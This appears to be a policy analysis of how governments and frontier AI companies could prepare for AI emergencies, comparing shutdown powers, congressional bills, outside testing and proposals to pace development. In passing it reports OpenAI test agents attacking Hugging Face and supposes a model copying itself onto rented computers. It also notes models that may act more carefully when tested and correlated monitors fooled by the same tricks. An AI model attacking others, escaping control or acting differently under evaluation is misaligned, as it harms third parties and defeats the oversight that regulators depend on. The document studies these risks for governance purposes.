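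The United States also lacks milder remedies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials have no trusted process for evaluating a security flaw and no proportionate ways to respond to one. In this case a better classifier dealt with the reported jailbreak, so a formal order to install one within a week might have been enough. Officials say they first asked for a fix, and that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Without a published procedure, outsiders can't judge whether a few hours of asking was a reasonable attempt.

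### What other governments could do

The European Union's AI Act already gives the Commission the power to block a frontier model, which the US government had to improvise. But the Commission has never used this power, and gathering enough evidence to defend such a decision in court could take months.

Britain has no law aimed at frontier models. In an extreme emergency, ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These regulations need Parliament's approval within a week and lapse after 30 days. Ministers did not use this power even for COVID-19, so they seem very unlikely to use it unless a disaster is already in progress.

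| | Main way to stop a model | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export-control letter to one company | Hours | Use and training by American staff; foreign models |
| European Union | Commission order under the AI Act | Untested, probably much slower | Use outside the Union |
| United Kingdom | Requests to companies, or temporary emergency regulations | Untested | Models that run abroad |
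| China | Security assessment before a public launch | Before release | Models that companies use only internally |

European and British officials also have less physical control, because a regulator in Brussels or London can stop local customers from using a model but cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. The reverse problem arose in June, when European customers lost both models because of a letter from an American department to an American company. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open political debate.

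### Testing preparedness without a forecast

A government might have to do more than withdraw a product. In an August 2026 pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues looked at what else it might have to do, using capability-based planning, which defence and disaster planners already use. Planners imagine many different disasters and look for abilities that most of them require, rather than preparing for the most likely one.

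Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody has to notice, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off. A government can check today whether all three are in place without knowing how likely such an escape is.

The pilot covered four kinds of threat. For each, the researchers picked three two-way choices and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations.

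| Threat | The three choices |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access is concentrated or widespread; the harm is tangible or intangible; recursive self-improvement has happened or not |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or not; the user is authorised or not; the AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Someone intends the outcome or not; the user is authorised or not; access is concentrated or widespread |
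| AI and cyberattacks | Someone intends the outcome or not; access is concentrated or widespread; the AI acts alone or a person approves |

The grid is meant to stop planners from writing the same scenario repeatedly. In an older American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, so the list of capabilities that officials drew from it also leaned heavily towards terrorism. Four complete sets would make 32 scenarios, but the pilot had 28 or 29.

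The researchers then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model's deployment or cutting off its computing power. For each capability in each scenario, they asked three screening questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a generally competent government do it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?

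They also scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. For example, the escaped model scenario clearly creates a need for the power to cut off computing, and the response may well fail without it. Officials could not use this power in time without preparation if they first had to find out which companies were hosting the copies and then get a court order. It would score highly for effectiveness, but also for side effects if a hospital used the same data centre.

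A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the pilot's "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are no more than 2. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only measures able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%. Coordination is nearly always useful, but it rarely ends an emergency unless the government can also take decisive action.

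The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The most worrying result was that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of those 13 at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time (0.9^12). A country could therefore fill most of its gaps and still be unable to respond. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. One scenario about a race to build AGI had none, perhaps because emergency responders can do little by the time such a race looks like an emergency.

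These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings. Nobody has recaptured an escaped frontier model, so they had to guess what would work. They also rated each capability as if any preparatory measures it would normally build on were missing, which probably makes improvisation look harder. The pilot covered at most 364 of the 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario (65 × 28) that a complete study would have to rate, many of them with several experts.

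A more important limit here is that the study describes what a government would need without assessing what any particular government has. It supports the claim that preparing for a loss of control is demanding, but it cannot show that Britain or the United States has failed to prepare.

### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Britain's method of ranking risks is one of the best documented, so its gaps are easy to see. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and any risk officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The sources they cite for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed.

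The likelihood limit, about 1 in 100,000 per year, is low enough that it should exclude few risks. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century would put the yearly risk at about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. But officials must agree on an estimate of the risk before they can apply the limit, and AI experts disagree enormously about it.

The two-year limit probably excludes more, because it cuts off the period in which AI models may differ most from today's. It suits floods and strikes, which officials can judge from past experience. In two years, the tasks that models can handle would become about 11 times as long at METR's long-run doubling time and about 64 times as long at its recent one. A danger more than two years away would not enter the assessment until officials had at most two years left to build what the response requires.

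Britain's pandemic planning shows the risk of preparing for one expected disaster. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a large exercise called Cygnus, which found that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had prepared for a different disease, and officials had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations, leaving weaknesses that would have mattered with either disease. A later review of the risk assessment recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how one failure causes another.

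A government's AI emergency plan could fail if it covers only one kind of threat. If officials prepare only for foreign spies stealing a model's weights, they may arrange good security at data centres and a quick way to contact the intelligence services. Neither would help much if the model was already running on computers all over the world, or if its developer was hiding the problem.

Britain has begun to correct for this. A separate National Capabilities Assessment examines what the government could do in a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a team tried to find flaws in the results. But the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that slowly makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The Government Office for Science has also described five possible worlds of AI in 2030,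 but these scenarios don't set out which official should do what.

### RAND Europe's assessment

Negele and colleagues judged preparedness by a broader standard in their RAND Europe study. They assessed how well European governments understand developments in frontier AI, how strong Europe's position is in the AI industry, and whether its policies are coherent and properly funded. They concluded that Europe is underprepared in all three areas.

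The evidence is strongest on industry. Europe hosted about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Europe also had little of the top research talent and paid far more for electricity than the United States. The researchers found the European Union's strategies increasingly ambitious but too small and fragmented. They fear that Europe will become either deeply dependent on foreign AI or economically and strategically marginal.

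The June episode, six months after the study came out, was an unusually direct example of such dependence. But a strong industry does not guarantee a good emergency response. Europe could double its computing power and still not know whom to call when a model escapes. The United States leads in almost everything the study counts as industrial strength, yet it had to improvise with Anthropic. A domestic industry does give a government leverage, because officials can shut down a data centre more easily when it is in their own country.

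The study's main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission should order a preparedness report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions could adapt, and how it could help to keep the peace. Such a report could help because several Commission departments and 27 governments would have to agree on a plan, and Draghi's report at least gave them a common account of the problem. However, some steps, such as naming an official to take charge in a crisis, need no further study.

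### Existing plans and exercises

China includes AI in its general emergency system more clearly than other governments do. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

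These guidelines are not binding, and most of China's AI rules still deal with undesirable content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. But the authorities acted quickly in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The response was useful practice, but the problem was modest, and telling state employees to stop using a program is much easier than containing one that has escaped.

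American preparation is mostly for cyberattacks. Besides the voluntary framework, Trump's June order gave several agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks and help hospitals, local banks and utilities get better security tools. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly found software flaws and decide which to repair first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already run the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. The order does not mention biological weapons, and it assigns no agency to deal with a model that has escaped from its developer.

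The European Union revised its plan for large cyber incidents in 2025, setting out who does what when an attack hits several countries. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the rules on reporting incidents all assume that the official who gets the report can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. A 24-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the official then spends a week finding out who has the power to act.

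Plans for other AI emergencies exist mainly outside government. RAND has published an outline for responding to a loss of control, and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience has worked on AI security incidents. Each covers only one kind of crisis, though in depth. Plans also become outdated. The American list with 12 terrorism scenarios dates from the mid-2000s but still shaped official planning long after the threats had changed.

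The cheapest improvements are administrative. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and check whether officials already know the people they would need at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House research, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials built such networks after the crisis had begun.

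### Emergencies that existing agencies can handle

The claim that governments are unprepared is weakest for cyberattacks and epidemics. In the pilot, the gap between what scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology, compared with 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. These figures are rough, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Doctors treat an infection in much the same way whether or not an AI helped someone make it, and a hospital's IT staff can install a patch without knowing who found the flaw. Trump could give cybersecurity agencies 30-day deadlines because they already had staff, legal powers and a list of people to call.

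A government that took this seriously might spend any additional money on laboratories, vaccines and network security rather than on a new AI agency. That would fit Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's case for resilience, and the spending would still be useful if AI progress slowed.

Existing agencies could still fail. Britain had a respected public health system in early 2020, but it was planning for the wrong disease. AI could also help criminals attack thousands of organisations at once, when the agencies have only enough staff to help a few dozen. More than a third of what the cyber and biological scenarios required still had to be prepared in advance.

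Loss of control is harder because no existing agency has the job of recapturing a model. An intelligence service might trace the copies and the police might seize some computers, but both would depend on the developer to explain what they were dealing with. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong until six days after the attack ended, which was too late for any official to stop it.

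## Further duties proposed for frontier companies

Frontier companies decide how thoroughly to test a model, who may use it inside the company and whether to sell it. During 2026, members of Congress, California's governor and several of the companies proposed legal duties that would govern some of these decisions. The usual argument for placing these duties on the companies is that they create the risk, know the most about it, can act first and receive the profits.

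### Why the company should carry them

A company that trains a dangerous model creates a risk that would not otherwise exist. This is clearest when a model acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, because no customer or criminal was involved. The argument is weaker for misuse, because someone who uses a model to break into a hospital carries much of the blame, and restricting one model achieves little if five others would have helped just as well.

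Companies know the most about their models, but they have not always used that knowledge well. OpenAI was slow to notice July's attack, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was speeding up. This knowledge is a good reason to require companies to test their models and share the results, but not to let them be the judges of those results.

Speed matters mainly in an emergency. A developer can cut off a model in seconds, whereas the Commerce Department needed a letter and Anthropic's cooperation to do it in hours. But deciding how safe a model must be before release can wait a few weeks, so the company need not be the one to decide. The company's profit bears more on who should pay than on who should decide. Since part of the risk falls on outsiders, it seems fair to charge the company for inspections and for the harm it causes.

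None of this gives a company the right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". OpenAI concedes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. The secretive action against his company in June lends this worry some support, since a decision is not legitimate merely because an official made it. But until a government sets a limit, a company that releases a model is choosing how much risk the public runs. The grounds therefore support requiring companies to test, disclose and stop, and having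 a public body with published rules decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The proposals compared

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, sets out what the company thinks governments should require of developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that in October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

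*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

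| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model | Overrides state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | At least one qualified outside evaluator | Several options, including court-ordered bans | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly |
| Anthropic, October draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | Yes, some laws |
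| OpenAI, June blueprint | The federal testing centre, plus private auditors | None; the centre only recommends | Yes, on the same frontier risks |
| Hassabis | A standards body, funded mostly by industry | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Not addressed |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | July version: yes. Revised version: keeps stronger state laws |
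| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Keeps stronger state laws |

The proposals' treatment of state law, shown in the last column, changed quickly. FRONTIER grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would override so many state laws. The July bill still barred states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter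 than the federal ones.

Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the bills' chances. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, and he could veto a bill.

### Compulsory outside testing

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to start engaging an outside evaluator regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review of its conclusions. A company that skipped required evaluations would face penalties that grew with repeated violations and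 its worldwide revenue.

To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies in high-stakes cases, and that companies pay into a common fund. Its October draft was weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and companies could pay them directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient so that companies would hire them again.

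Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the evaluators. The July version sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $365 million would be 0.7% of revenue.

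The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both arguments are good, but the federal testing centre has a tiny budget and may not publish its assessments. A law that relied on it alone would need to fix both problems.

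The White House has acted sooner than Congress on outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI ("super intelligence") Force has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December. The September accord set no deadline for this.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

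### Approval before release

MONITOR would make approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a recent bill in Congress that proposed a similar requirement, with the Energy Department running the tests. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable.

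OpenAI wants evaluation of the most capable models to be compulsory, but would not require approval for their release. The federal centre would test each model and recommend safeguards. The company would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish how it had responded to the recommendations. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI went further around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, when it openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

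The rule for missed deadlines determines whether companies can release a model that the centre has not evaluated in time. If the centre can evaluate 12 models a year and companies submit 20, eight would go on sale without an evaluation under OpenAI's rule, while a strict approval rule would make them wait. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's requirement would bind companies only in proportion to the centre's capacity. A hostile administration could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting the centre's budget. Under strict approval, the same cut would delay the companies' products, giving them a reason to lobby for more inspectors.

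Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, falls between the two. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations to release the model. But if the government ran out of time, the company could release the model anyway.

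Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their riskiest products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate and would have to renew its charter every ten years. Executives would have to certify the company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. A charter could address dangers that arise before a product is released, but her framework does not define "AI company", and ten years is a very long time between renewals in this industry.

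### Blocking or recalling a model

Anthropic's June framework lists four situations in which an agency might step in:

- the company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place

The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The first three situations are useful because the agency can prove them without winning a scientific argument. It is much easier to show that an evaluator had four days to test a model than to show that the model could cause a disaster.

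The October draft kept little of this. Bot Mutiny reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials would have to show this to a court. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but it used the framework's most cautious option on government power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

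Hashim's objection seems right about biological weapons. A model that could teach someone to make a pathogen might not pose an "imminent" danger until that person had spent months in a laboratory, by which time blocking the model would no longer help. But Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products in one evening over evidence that later looked weak. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed a better compromise, in which an emergency order takes effect immediately but lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

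Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend development as well as release if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "imminent" raises the same difficulty here. The AI Kill Switch Act, from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that would give the state a similar power, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

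All these powers work only on models that a company runs on its own or rented computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, people everywhere can keep their copies, so blocking an open model is effective only before its release.

### Models in use inside the company

The attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released, and several of these proposals would not have covered it. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to report incidents involving "deployed models", but its own agents were in a test. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes structured testing. Anthropic's framework counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

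The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is broader because its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. The July attack would very probably qualify. A similarly short addition to the definition in California's law would thus have closed the gap that the state's officials found.

Reports describe what has already happened, and only some proposals would require checks beforehand. SAFE would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. Newsom's experts want independent testing at every stage of training and use. Amodei's latest proposals, of 30 November, would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. Anthropic's June framework proposes only that six-monthly risk reports cover internal models that are substantially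 riskier than those on sale, so staff could use such a model for months before a report mentioned it.

A strict rule requiring approval before any internal use of a new model could also keep a company from learning about some of the model's dangers. OpenAI discovered some of the failures of its model for very long tasks only because employees tried it on real work. A law could instead allow sealed tests without approval, require a check before a small group uses the model for real work, and require a fuller check before the whole company does.

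### Security of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so most of the other duties lose their effect after a theft. Anthropic would require developers to protect weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and their own staff, and to hire people to try to break in. Developers would tell the agency what kinds of weakness these attempts found and which they had fixed. OpenAI proposes a similar but less detailed duty for unreleased weights, while Hassabis would only encourage strong security and vetting of key staff.

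None of the three specifies how strong the security must be. Anthropic would scale it to "the consequences of compromise", which a company could interpret in its own favour. A clearer rule would name the attacker that the defences should withstand, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and have government teams test them by trying to break in. Anthropic supports trials of government-run attacks, but only as the field matures. The July text of FRONTIER would at least make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, even if it caused no injury.

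Compulsory testing makes this duty harder to meet, because every outside evaluator gives attackers another possible way in. Anthropic proposes that evaluators with privileged access meet security standards that match their access. This is sensible, but small nonprofits may not be able to afford the required security.

### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay after its model has hurt someone. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face's case against OpenAI would be fairly simple under such a rule. A hospital attacked by a criminal using a model might still struggle to hold the developer liable, because the model would have done what its user intended. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* mentions another House draft that would make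 it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

The companies' proposals would mostly keep existing liability in place. Anthropic says compliance with a federal law should not give a company immunity from state claims. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" but goes no further. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the hardest part of the blueprint is turning that principle into a workable standard.

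Liability is attractive because officials do not have to know the right safeguard in advance. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to avoid them. But this works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a precaution costing $2 billion would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average (1% of $1 trillion), so it is worth buying. But it would save the company at most $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but probably no insurer would cover the full $1 trillion. Liability therefore works better as a supplement to testing than as a replacement for it.

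### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Amodei wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly passengers in it. He argues that frontier models, like aircraft, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies build them badly.

The general procedure for regulating aviation carries over well to AI. An aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe, rather than leaving the regulator to show that it is dangerous. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all, while a separate agency investigates crashes. Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so the industry learns from them, but California's AI law has no equivalent reporting system.

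The engineering methods carry over much less. Regulators expect an airliner system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not establish so low a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of well-understood parts. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). AI developers cannot do this reliably, because nobody can list a model's parts and their failure rates, and copies of a model share the same flaws. Two monitoring programs that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, but they could still miss 1% if both use the same model and are fooled by the same tricks.

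Another difference from aircraft is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully. Testing a model can also endanger outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test, whereas an aircraft in a hangar endangers hardly anyone. Developers change their models every few months, while certifying a new airliner takes years. However, the FAA has a procedure for modified designs, which resembles the rule in Gottheimer's bill that a substantial modification triggers a new review.

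Amodei would accept either a government tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that those inspections need to be rigorous, particularly if the AI company pays the organisation that tests it. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf, and it delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system whose risks Boeing had underestimated pushed their noses down.

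Amodei expects the comparison to aircraft to become outdated. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and may need stricter rules.

### The case against new duties

In September, after several company leaders had called for a slower pace, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. A skeptic might answer that they want rules that will bankrupt their smaller rivals. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned of such "regulatory moats" in a September paper that Bogen co-wrote, Broadband Breakfast reports. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $500 million.

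Most of the proposals try to spare small companies. Anthropic's thresholds would exclude nearly all start-ups, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. Thresholds don't help a challenger that has just crossed them, so a sliding scale of fees would be fairer. But large companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Anthropic's October draft would have cost Anthropic less than its June framework, and OpenAI's blueprint gives the government no power to refuse OpenAI a release. Hassabis would have industry provide most of the money for the standards body, though with federal oversight and independent experts on its board. Compulsory fees would make that arrangement safer. According to the same September paper, industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights.

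Regulators' lack of knowledge is a more serious objection to approval than to the other duties. Amodei grants the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. Approving a model requires predicting what it will do in millions of conversations, which is harder than understanding the single event in an incident report. METR's staff could challenge Anthropic's account only after weeks with internal data, so it would make sense to put government evaluators inside companies first and give their agency the power to refuse a release once they know what to look for. Congress would have to write both steps into the same law, because otherwise it might never grant that power.

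Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei says drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he fears that this system will hold up medical advances made with AI. The proposed AI reviews are far shorter. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical level, and released the model on 3 September. A 30-day review starting on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release. With Gottheimer's extension, it would have ended on 6 October, and customers would have waited about a month longer. That seems a reasonable wait for a model that OpenAI itself had put in its highest danger category, provided the review ended on time.

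The most influential objection in Washington is competition with China, and even Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But a review of a finished model would delay its sale while the company's research continued. Stronger security would make the model harder for a foreign government to steal. Hassabis would also apply the tests to foreign models that enter the American market, though American rules could not stop people abroad from using them. The objection is stronger against checks on internal use, which could slow research directly. Those checks are also the most likely to have prevented July's attack, so Congress cannot avoid some trade-off between faster research and preventing such attacks.

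Amodei knows from experience the danger of fixing standards too early. He says a rigid list of safety requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, and that a company can revise its own list much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, favours competing private verifiers over trying to write perfect rules and freeze them, according to Capitol Releases. FRONTIER comes closest to Freedman's view because it sets no binding federal safety standards. This makes it the most adaptable of the three bills, but also the most dependent on how strict the verifiers choose to be.

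A law can instead fix who must submit to testing, who decides and what the penalties are, and leave the tests themselves to a body that revises them often. Hassabis suggests revising them every quarter at first. This gives officials wide discretion, which an administration could use against a company it disliked. Anthropic's June framework would therefore require officials to treat equally capable models alike and let companies appeal quickly to a court. SAFE would also let the government set and revise the standards, but most of its provisions would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could order an emergency halt but would have no embedded evaluators to tell it when to do so.

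## Proposals to slow development, within and between countries

Most of the bills in Congress would control models one at a time. In the summer of 2026, some of the people who build the models asked for a broader limit on how fast the best ones improve. According to Fist and Khan in *should we pace ai self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees, from every American frontier company, signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

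Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI companies don't just slow down. Suppose each company would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race. It can still take the lead by racing if its rivals slow down, and it has to race to keep up if they don't. Each company therefore races whatever the others do, unless something lets it rely on them to slow down too.

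### Amodei's two essays

Amodei proposed a way out on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded him that AI was improving too fast: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies accept embedded evaluators, who can check whether the companies keep their promises.
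2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. In the essay, every measure that would slow Anthropic depended on somebody else. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) contrasts that commitment with the position of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned over the same dangers.

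Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about today's dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that the companies would spend the time on safety, and that lessons from today's models would apply to much more capable ones.

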